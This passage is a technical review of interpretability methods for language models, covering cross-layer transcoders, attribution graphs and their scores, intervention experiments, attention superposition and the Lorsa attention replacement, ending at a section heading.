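They first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT and fix all attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Finally, at each layer and token position, they add a constant vector equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly.

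The match is exact only for that prompt, and only if nothing is changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

As in the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Attention heads and normalisation become fixed linear operations, and the error vectors are constants. The residual stream at any point is therefore a weighted sum of token embeddings, feature activations and errors, and the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold.

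For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ at position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ at position $c_t$, the direct effect is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \bigl(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\bigr)^{\!\top} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The matrix $J$ sums the contributions of every route from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. At each step, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and frozen attention weight.

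Suppose the stream has two dimensions and there is no normalisation. Feature $s$ in layer 1 is active at 2 on some word. It writes $(1, 0)$ to the MLP output of layer 1 and $(0.5, 1)$ to that of layer 2 per unit of activation, for a total of $(1.5, 1)$. Feature $t$ reads the direction $(2, -0.5)$ in layer 3, at a later word. The only route between the two words is a layer-3 head that attends to the earlier word with weight 0.4 and swaps the two coordinates. The head delivers $0.4 \times (1, 1.5) = (0.4, 0.6)$, whose dot product with $(2, -0.5)$ is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. Since $s$ is active at 2, the edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$.

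If $t$ also receives $-0.3$ from a token embedding and $0.2$ from an error node, its total input is 0.9. This is above its threshold of 0.5, so $t$ fires at 0.9. Halving $s$ would halve the edge and lower the total to 0.4, which would turn $t$ off. Upstream changes therefore have a linear effect on a feature's input but not on its output.

These edges are exact, whereas the edges in *Sparse Feature Circuits* were estimates. They also take little compute, because one backward pass from a target node, with gradients blocked at all frozen components, gives the weights of all edges into it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). But they are exact only for the local replacement model, so they may not describe how the original model works.

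### Attribution graphs and their scores

The result is an attribution graph, with nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the most likely output tokens, and the error at each layer and position. An error node sends edges to later nodes but receives none, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

Even on a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $\hat A$, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and the total over paths of every length is

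$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

Two scores measure how much of the influence avoids error nodes. For a single output logit $t$, and with $E$ as the set of embedding nodes, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write them as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

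where $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from embeddings and features instead of errors, and the logit itself counts with weight 1. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. Completeness gives partial credit for each node whose immediate inputs are mostly features.

Suppose the logit gets 70% of its input from one feature and the rest from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token embedding and the rest from another error node. The replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, and the completeness score is $(0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8)/(1 + 0.7) \approx 0.74$. If a second feature, also with 80% of its input explained, sits between the first and the embedding, the replacement score drops to 0.45 but completeness rises slightly, to 0.76. Longer paths therefore lower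 the replacement score even if each feature's input is just as well explained.

Pruning uses the same influence values. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The table shows the tradeoff on one prompt, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

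| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then sorts the remaining nodes into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

### An acronym, from graph to intervention

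18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so the three features form one supernode.

The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These "say" features lead to a "say DAG" feature and to the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one. "National" contributes very little, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

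To test this account, they changed the features in the original model. For each supernode, they flipped the sign of its activations, calculated the effect on the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and ran the model with those outputs fixed at the altered values. They fixed the outputs because adding the change at every layer could count it twice, since the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. The layers after the range ran normally, except that the attention patterns stayed frozen.

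Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. As the graph predicts, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activation of the "say DA_" features. However, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" changed the output only slightly. For "say _A", an effect appeared when the researchers multiplied its activation by $-5$ instead of $-1$. They attribute the weak effect partly to "say _A" containing only one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

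The successes are weaker evidence than they look. When attention is frozen, suppressing a feature is almost bound to suppress the features it connects to directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same linear path. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effect reaches the next feature and the output. They also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output, which further weakens the evidence.

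For the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's attribution graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size, and these combine to give 95. The graph also has lookup features between the input and the output, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

The lookup features are necessary because a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. Its input on 1+4 plus its input on 2+3 must therefore equal its input on 1+3 plus its input on 2+4. If its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the threshold, its input on 1+3 or 2+4 must be as well, so a single step cannot produce a feature that responds only when the sum is 5.

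When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. These results are good evidence for two separate pathways, but the exact arithmetic inside the last-digit pathway remains uncertain.

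### Are the graphs better than those from single-layer transcoders?

Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT for 18L with a set of single-layer transcoders that also had 10 million features in total. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the single-layer transcoder graph. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the single-layer transcoder graph, but the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Across 260 prompts, switching to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method.

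A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap in replacement scores comes from path length. If about 80% of the input is explained at each step, a CLT path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence. At 78%, a single-layer transcoder path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both are close to the measured scores, though the path lengths and scores come from different prompts. So the CLT appears to explain each step about as well as single-layer transcoders do, but it needs fewer steps.

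The researchers' other baseline was the model's own neurons, with weak activations set to zero because stronger ones are easier to interpret. The neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction error and automated interpretability ratings.

A graph with fewer steps is better only if the original model doesn't perform the missing steps. In the single-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the CLT graph is easier to read but gets the mechanism wrong.

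Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the original model's behaviour by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The graphs' influence values had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these effects, though the researchers applied each ablation over only three layers, a choice they call arbitrary.

A broader test compared the downstream effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over more layers, and the size of the changes became much less accurate than their direction. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct the MLPs better.

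Single-layer transcoders had cosine similarities similar to the CLT's. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, although with the largest set it grew slightly faster in later layers. The CLT therefore had better graph scores but did not clearly match the original mechanism more closely.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, older methods could explain this behaviour, so their own method is arguably worse on such prompts.

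They also gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which the lack of an explanation for attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". Later methods add this explanation.

Error nodes can also hide a computation completely. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of that kind. This limitation makes jailbreaks harder to study, since they often rely on unusual text.

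The graphs also show only active features, although inactive features can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question is about a familiar name. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires guessing which prompts to compare.

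Reading the graphs remains slow because, even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Individual features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a feature they would label "say 'during'" is active in only some of the contexts where the model outputs the word.

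Each graph covers a single prompt. In principle, the fixed weights between features could describe a circuit for all prompts, as in the greater-than example, but with millions of features many of these weights connect pairs that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights went unused. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often the two are active together:

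$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) made the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. But it can rank connections with extremely small weights highly, and it misses inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as that feature. Restricting the analysis to features active on addition problems worked better, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable.

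### Open tools and better training

Anthropic did not release the CLTs for its own models, but the open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) soon let other researchers trace similar circuits. It computes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using either CLTs or single-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers a version that requires no programming.

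Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". As in an earlier Anthropic study of Haiku, the graph contained Texas features on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas features by $-4$ and set California features to 10 times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is good evidence that the features represent the state, although such large changes provide little evidence about the exact edge weights.

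*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a CLT to the greater-than task in GPT-2. The CLT recovered interesting structure with little guidance, but the circuit differed in some ways from the one Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023. Goodfire takes this as a hint that sparse replacements may break up a computation differently.

Draye, Palit and colleagues' *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open training library, also made CLTs easier to train. Training a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100s. The library's CLTs for that model and GPT-2 reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, though scores from different models and prompts are hard to compare. The researchers also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so reconstruction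 error remains the training target.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues changed how a CLT chooses its active features. For each token, their Cross-Layer TopK method ranks the features of all layers together, by activation times the size of their joined decoder vectors, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. Their main baseline, Per-Layer TopK, is also a CLT despite its name. It keeps the same number of features in every layer, so the two methods differ only in how they distribute active features across layers.

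They trained both on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and added a CLT that used JumpReLU. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

At 360 active features, ranking across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. The comparison with JumpReLU is less reliable because 41.2% of the JumpReLU CLT's features had stopped firing, versus about 3% for the other two CLTs, and better tuning might have helped it.

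The JumpReLU results also show that a model with worse reconstruction can have higher graph scores. That CLT had the worst FVU in the table but a higher replacement score than Per-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the CLT's larger number of active features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) similarly reports that an SAE design with slightly worse reconstruction than a standard SAE scored higher on both graph measures.

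Cross-Layer TopK performs better by allocating more active features to the layers where reconstruction is hardest. Layer 16 gets about 14 active features per token and layer 36 gets about 0.9, so features from earlier layers reconstruct much of the last layers' outputs. An attribution graph will then attribute much of what the last layers produce to earlier layers, even if the last layers compute it themselves in the original model. Zhuo and colleagues measured reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, none of which would reveal this error.

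## Attention layers replaced by thousands of one-direction heads

Attribution graphs built with CLTs still use the model's original attention heads to move information between tokens. Replacing an attention layer is harder than replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder, because the new units must determine which tokens to read as well as what to write. One method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces a layer's 12 or 32 heads with thousands of simpler ones.

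The case for replacing attention layers with thousands of one-direction heads depends on attention superposition, the hypothesis that one head holds several units of attention behaviour and that one unit may be spread over several heads. If each head already did one job, splitting it up would only make circuits larger.

### Evidence for attention superposition

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives good examples of the first half of the hypothesis, drawn from what individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do on ordinary text. Earlier work had found an early-layer head that attends from one newline to the previous one and helps the model track the width of a line. The paper shows that the same head also attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's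 queries, keys and outputs, and they account for most of what the researchers saw it do.

Other heads that seem to do several things may do only one. A head known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions also does related things on other text, such as identifying which speaker is about to talk in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single general job, repeating content the model has already marked as relevant, though they aren't fully convinced. They note that a more direct test of whether a head does several things would be to split it into separate heads and check that these together reproduce the original.

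The idea that one unit is spread over several heads is harder to test. An early toy task used skip-trigrams, patterns in which a token and a much earlier one jointly predict the next. After "keep", for example, "in" suggests "mind" and "at" suggests "bay". A head could attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but its OV part receives only "keep" and so writes the same output in both cases. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the task was meant to force superposition, since a single head can't distinguish these patterns. Whether it does is disputed, because one head that copies and another that does the opposite may be enough to solve the task perfectly.

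In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described another toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. They assumed a set of true attention units and gave the model fewer heads than units. The heads stored the units in an arrangement much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with five units in two heads.

In a simplified version, the two heads are the axes of a plane, and each of the five units has a direction 72 degrees from the next. When one unit is active at strength 1, reading all five back from the two heads gives 1 for that unit, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about $-0.81$ for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the active unit, at 0.69. But if two units that aren't neighbours are active together, both come out as zero, and the inactive unit between them comes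 out at 0.31. As with features in MLP layers, the scheme works only if the units are rarely active at the same time.

Results from real models are less clear-cut. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature reads a direction at an earlier token, moves it with a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns and writes a direction at a later token. Restricting each feature to a single head's pattern usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

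Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that units are spread across heads. But some of the gap could arise because a mixture of heads is more flexible than a single head, and would probably fit at least somewhat better even if units were not spread across heads.

### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

In an earlier, more ambitious attempt, Jermyn and colleagues built an attention layer with many more heads than the original and trained it to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They intended each new head to be one attention unit.

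A wide layer can match the original without having simple heads, so they added a penalty on complexity. After studying many candidates, they found that one of the following form had all the theoretical properties they wanted:

$$\bigl(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and a low value encourages the matrix to use few dimensions.

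The penalty separates unrelated behaviours if $\beta$ is above ½ and keeps induction in one head if $\beta$ is below 1. Suppose the original layer implements two unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which needs one QK dimension and one OV dimension with singular value 1. Putting both in one head gives QK and OV nuclear norms of 2 each, for a penalty of $4^\beta$. Giving each its own head gives a total penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, which is smaller than $4^\beta$ when $\beta$ is above ½. Now suppose an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever followed it, uses three QK dimensions for matching and five OV dimensions for copying. The penalty is $15^\beta$ for a single head and 15 for 15 heads with one QK and one OV dimension each, so the single head has the smaller penalty when $\beta$ is below 1.

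Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers suspect the training was poorly optimised. Large numbers of heads were difficult to run efficiently, the loss had many settings, and there was no clear measure for comparing versions. They concluded that the approach could probably work, but not easily, and turned to smaller experiments that each isolate one part of the problem.

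In one of those experiments, some features in the multitoken transcoders shared nearly the same mixture of heads, which suggests that they are parts of one behaviour that acts on several dimensions at once. Jermyn and colleagues expected to find many small groups of such features, for behaviours like skip-trigrams, and a few large ones for copying, but they found a smooth range of sizes. If attention behaviours vary this much in size, any replacement that limits every unit to one direction will split some of them across several units.

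They also tried training SAEs on attention outputs. This is much easier than replacing the layer, because an SAE needs only one token position at a time. The features are broadly interpretable. Some respond to induction, for instance when an earlier repetition suggests that "board" comes next, and others to succession, as from Monday to Tuesday. Adding them to CLT attribution graphs showed which layer and position an attention step belonged to. The improvement was smaller than they expected, because they could often have guessed the new features from the CLT graph.

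As with MLP layers, though, an SAE does not replace the layer's own computation. A feature is not tied to any particular head, so different heads may activate it on different prompts.

### How Lorsa works

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025) returns to the idea of a wide replacement layer, but its loss involves far fewer design choices. The method fixes the OV part of every head at one dimension from the start and controls sparsity by keeping a set number of heads.

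Let $x_j$ be the input to the attention layer at position $j$, and let head $h$ belong to a group $g$ of heads that share a QK part. For a token at position $i$, Lorsa computes

$$A^g_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^g x_i)\cdot(W_K^g x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}}\right),$$

$$v^h_j = w_v^h\cdot x_j, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A^g_{ij}\,v^h_j, \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{h\in S_i} z_i^h\, w_o^h.$$

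The first line is ordinary attention, with the same QK dimension $d_{QK}$ as a head in the original model. Each head reads a single number $v^h_j$ from every earlier token and averages these numbers using the attention weights. The result $z^h_i$ is the head's activation. $S_i$ is the set of $K$ heads with the largest activations at position $i$. Each head in $S_i$ writes its own direction $w_o^h$, scaled by its activation, and the other heads write nothing.

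As with a transcoder, training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y_i$ and the output of the original layer.

An activation can be broken down exactly into contributions from earlier tokens. For example, in the text "Harry Potter met Harry", a head at the last word could help predict a second "Potter".

| Token | Attention weight | Value read | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
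| Potter | 0.7 | 4 | 2.80 |
| met | 0.1 | $-1$ | $-0.10$ |
| Harry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to an activation of 2.80, nearly all of it from "Potter". He et al. call this breakdown the z pattern. They rescale $w_o^h$ to length 1 so that $z$ measures how much the head writes. An original head in Pythia-160M delivers a vector of 64 numbers from each token, so it has no single activation to break down this way.

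The z pattern differs from the attention pattern. Suppose another head in the same group reads a value of 0.1 from "Potter", 6 from "met" and 0 from either "Harry". It has the same attention weights, but most of its 0.67 activation comes from "met".

### Thousands of heads, far fewer attention patterns

He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger open model from Meta. By default, each group has as many heads as the QK dimension, which is 64 for Pythia and 128 for Llama. That gives roughly the following sizes per layer.

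| | Original heads | Lorsa heads | Separate QK parts | Active heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Each group in Pythia has two QK matrices with 64 columns each, plus 64 vectors for reading and 64 for writing, which gives it as many parameters as one original head. Replacing 12 heads with 96 groups therefore makes the layer eight times larger, although it has about 500 times as many heads. Sharing QK matrices within each group keeps the parameter count manageable, but it also means that Pythia's 6,000 heads have only about 96 attention patterns among them.

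The researchers would have preferred to give each head its own simple QK part. But reconstruction became much worse when they reduced the QK dimension below Pythia's original 64 while keeping the number of parameters the same, and also when they used fewer separate QK parts than the original layer has heads. Computing an attention pattern therefore seems to need many dimensions at once, even for a head that writes only one. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble reconstructing attention patterns from one-dimensional features.

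He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa could reuse the original QK weights. FVU was 11.2% when they trained Lorsa starting from those weights, 11.3% when they started from random weights, and 12.4% when they kept the original weights fixed. They conclude that training captures information the original QK weights don't contain.

That reading is possible, but the penalty for using the original weights is only about a tenth of the error. If most units were spread over several heads, the penalty would probably be larger, because a Lorsa head with a fixed original pattern can't combine the patterns of different heads. This suggests that the original patterns are good enough for most of the layer's output.

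The shared QK weights also make it uncertain whether one can understand a head by itself. Two heads in a group may have clear and different z patterns, but a change in those weights would alter both. He and colleagues acknowledge this concern. A z pattern shows which tokens a head drew on, but not which features of those tokens caused the model to attend to them.

### Comparison with attention SAEs

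Lorsa generally leaves more of the layer's output unexplained than an SAE trained on the same output. This is expected, since Lorsa has to predict that output from the layer's input.

The two methods' errors rise and fall together across layers and tokens, and their error vectors tend to point in similar directions, so combining the methods would probably not remove most of the error. He et al. suggest that both may be missing very rare features, or parts of the output that aren't sparse or linear.

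The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features. GPT-4o read eight texts in which a head or feature was strongly active and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to predict activations on four other texts with strong activations and four chosen at random. In a second version of the test, it predicted how much each earlier token contributed to an activation.

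On Pythia-160M, Lorsa did significantly better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in 15. At the 5% level used, about one of the 24 comparisons should be significant by chance. The paper fairly describes this as parity. The result is still useful because a Lorsa head also provides a fixed rule for how information moves, and this doesn't seem to make the heads harder to understand.

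### Familiar heads, and a sum

Among the Lorsa heads, He and colleagues found cleaner versions of several known types, including induction heads, successor heads (which go from "Monday" to "Tuesday", for example) and heads that attend almost entirely to the first token. They also describe a new type, subtoken induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens. If "Marion" appeared earlier as one token and the text now contains a separate "M", such a head promotes "arion". An ordinary induction head would not do this because "Marion" and "M" are different tokens.

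However, induction in Pythia-160M is not an especially strong case of attention superposition. Several heads seem to help, but path patching in the original model gave head 5.0 a contribution of 4.00, and the next-largest was 0.89.

The researchers plotted the activation of each arithmetic head in Llama-3.1-8B on every addition with operands from 0 to 99, then examined the heads active on "36 + 62 =". They describe six of those heads as follows.

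| Operand | Head | Active when the operand |
|---|---|---|
| First (36) | 16.20791 | is between 27 and 43 |
| First (36) | 16.20931 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| First (36) | 16.20947 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| Second (62) | 15.3646 | ends in 2 |
| Second (62) | 15.3813 | is between 55 and 99 |
| Second (62) | 15.4001 | is between 38 and 63 |

These heads identify a number only in combination. For example, 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 whose last digit is both one of 4, 5, 6 and one of 6, 7, 8. Likewise, 62 is the only number from 55 to 63 that ends in 2. The heads therefore carry enough information to the equals sign to determine the sum. This information is the same mix of last digits and rough sizes as in the CLT graph for Haiku's addition. SAE features on the same layers follow similar rules.

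The plots show when a head is active, but not whether later layers use all six signals. The first version of the paper also claimed that each arithmetic head corresponds to an "atomic operation", which is too strong. Head 15.3646 responds to the last digit of the second number in addition, to the last digit of the smaller number in subtraction, and to a second number of 2 or 12 in multiplication. Head 15.2770 has no clear role in addition or subtraction, but responds to numbers around 62 and their multiples in multiplication and division. These heads are narrower than the original ones, but several still need a different description for each kind of problem.

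Other heads in Llama attend to words on one theme, such as the presidency, from every later token in a sentence. He and colleagues hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available and so steer the model towards suitable vocabulary.

### Does Lorsa find better circuits?

The abstract claims that Lorsa has "superior circuit discovery properties" compared with SAEs. The April 2025 version supports this claim with case studies, and the conference abstract repeats the claim without a number. A direct test would take a behaviour such as IOI, ablate everything outside the circuit, and count how many Lorsa heads, SAE features or original heads the circuit needs to reach a given level of behavioural faithfulness. The April 2025 version does not include this comparison.

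The case studies show that one can find a Lorsa head for a known behaviour. He and colleagues used path patching, or estimated each head's contribution by multiplying its output by the gradient of the correct token's logit. These are reasonable ways to locate components, but a circuit also needs connections between them. In many attention circuits, one head affects a later head's queries or keys. The S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit change the queries of later heads, and an induction head's keys depend on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it. The researchers report that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads connected through queries or keys failed.

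They found such a circuit in a toy two-layer transformer. They replaced attention with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders, a combination that later work extends to larger models. To explain attention scores, they looked for the pairs of features that contributed most to them through the QK weights. They alternated this step with attribution through heads and transcoder features, which produced a clean graph of induction.

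This shows that the components can form a circuit, but the result is modest. Induction was already well understood, and the researchers found no interesting graphs that involved transcoder features, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. They also give no figures for the circuit's size or how well it reproduces the original model. Lorsa may well be better than attention SAEs for finding circuits, but these experiments don't establish that.

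### How many units are spread over several heads

Lorsa should also help measure how common attention superposition is. For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues estimated how much of the output came from each original head. They then counted the fewest original heads whose combined share exceeded 90%. For example, if the largest shares were 60% and 35%, the count would be two.

According to the paper's appendix, about half of the Lorsa heads came mostly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the remaining eighth from more than three. This means about half are spread over several original heads, but the main text gives the figure as about 25%. The two figures would agree if the main text counted only Lorsa heads spread over at least three original heads.

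Both figures describe the heads that training produced rather than measuring the original model directly, and training rewards any combination of original heads that lowers the error with few active units. The 90% cutoff also matters, because a head that gets 89% of its output from one original head counts as spread over two.

Units may also be spread over several layers, which Lorsa can't represent because each Lorsa replaces a single layer. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones at the same error. They chose those layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so other pairs may have less in common. Still, a circuit traced through Lorsa could include the same unit once for every layer it appears in, as circuits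 traced through single-layer transcoders do with features. He and colleagues suggest a cross-layer version might solve this.

### Why most of the heads never fired

The count of thousands of heads is also misleading because most of them were inactive. He et al. found the same problem in attention SAEs, even after searching for better training settings, while SAEs of the same size trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream had few dead features.

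The same research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, followed this up. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs occupy a smaller part of the residual stream than other activations do. Their measure is the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a large matrix of recorded activations and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, then

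$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. The effective rank was around 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss caused by removing the attention output, compared with 95.3% for the MLP output.

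A unit that starts with a random direction will then point partly into space the layer hardly uses. It is less likely to be among the most active units, so it may never receive a training signal. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the activations with the lowest effective rank also had the most dead features. The researchers call this a strong correlation and say the exact cause is unresolved.

To reduce dead features, they initialised every unit within the subspace that the activations occupy. Together with an optimiser suited to sparse activity, this cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an attention-output SAE with a million features. For Lorsa, they divided the heads into groups, each matched to one original head. They initialised each group with that head's QK weights and with reading and writing directions from the spaces that the head reads from and writes to.

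With 32,768 heads, this initialization sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction. In the earlier ablation, copying the QK weights had lowered the error by only 0.1 percentage points, so most of the gain probably comes from the reading and writing directions. The documentation for the group's software, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, now strongly recommends starting from the original attention weights. A newer Lorsa therefore begins much closer to the original heads than the ones in the 2025 experiments did, so the estimates of how many units are spread over several heads may not apply to it.

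## Attention patterns explained by features, and models with every layer replaced

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the source token. Two projects have tried to explain this. Researchers at Anthropic kept the original heads and split their attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. OpenMOSS replaced the heads with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders, so every layer has a sparse substitute. The OpenMOSS graphs have simpler parts, but each part is an approximation.

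### What frozen attention hides

In a graph built with CLTs, an edge between features at different positions sums the effect through every head, and every chain of heads, that could carry it, so the edge doesn't identify which heads are responsible. The graph also treats attention weights as constants, so it has no nodes for whatever produced them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that for many prompts these two missing pieces are the crux of the computation.

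Many graphs still don't explain attention patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* treats them as constants in its graphs of Qwen3 models, and methods that start from finished graphs have the same limitation. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes automatically, but its input graphs are computed with attention patterns held fixed.

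### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

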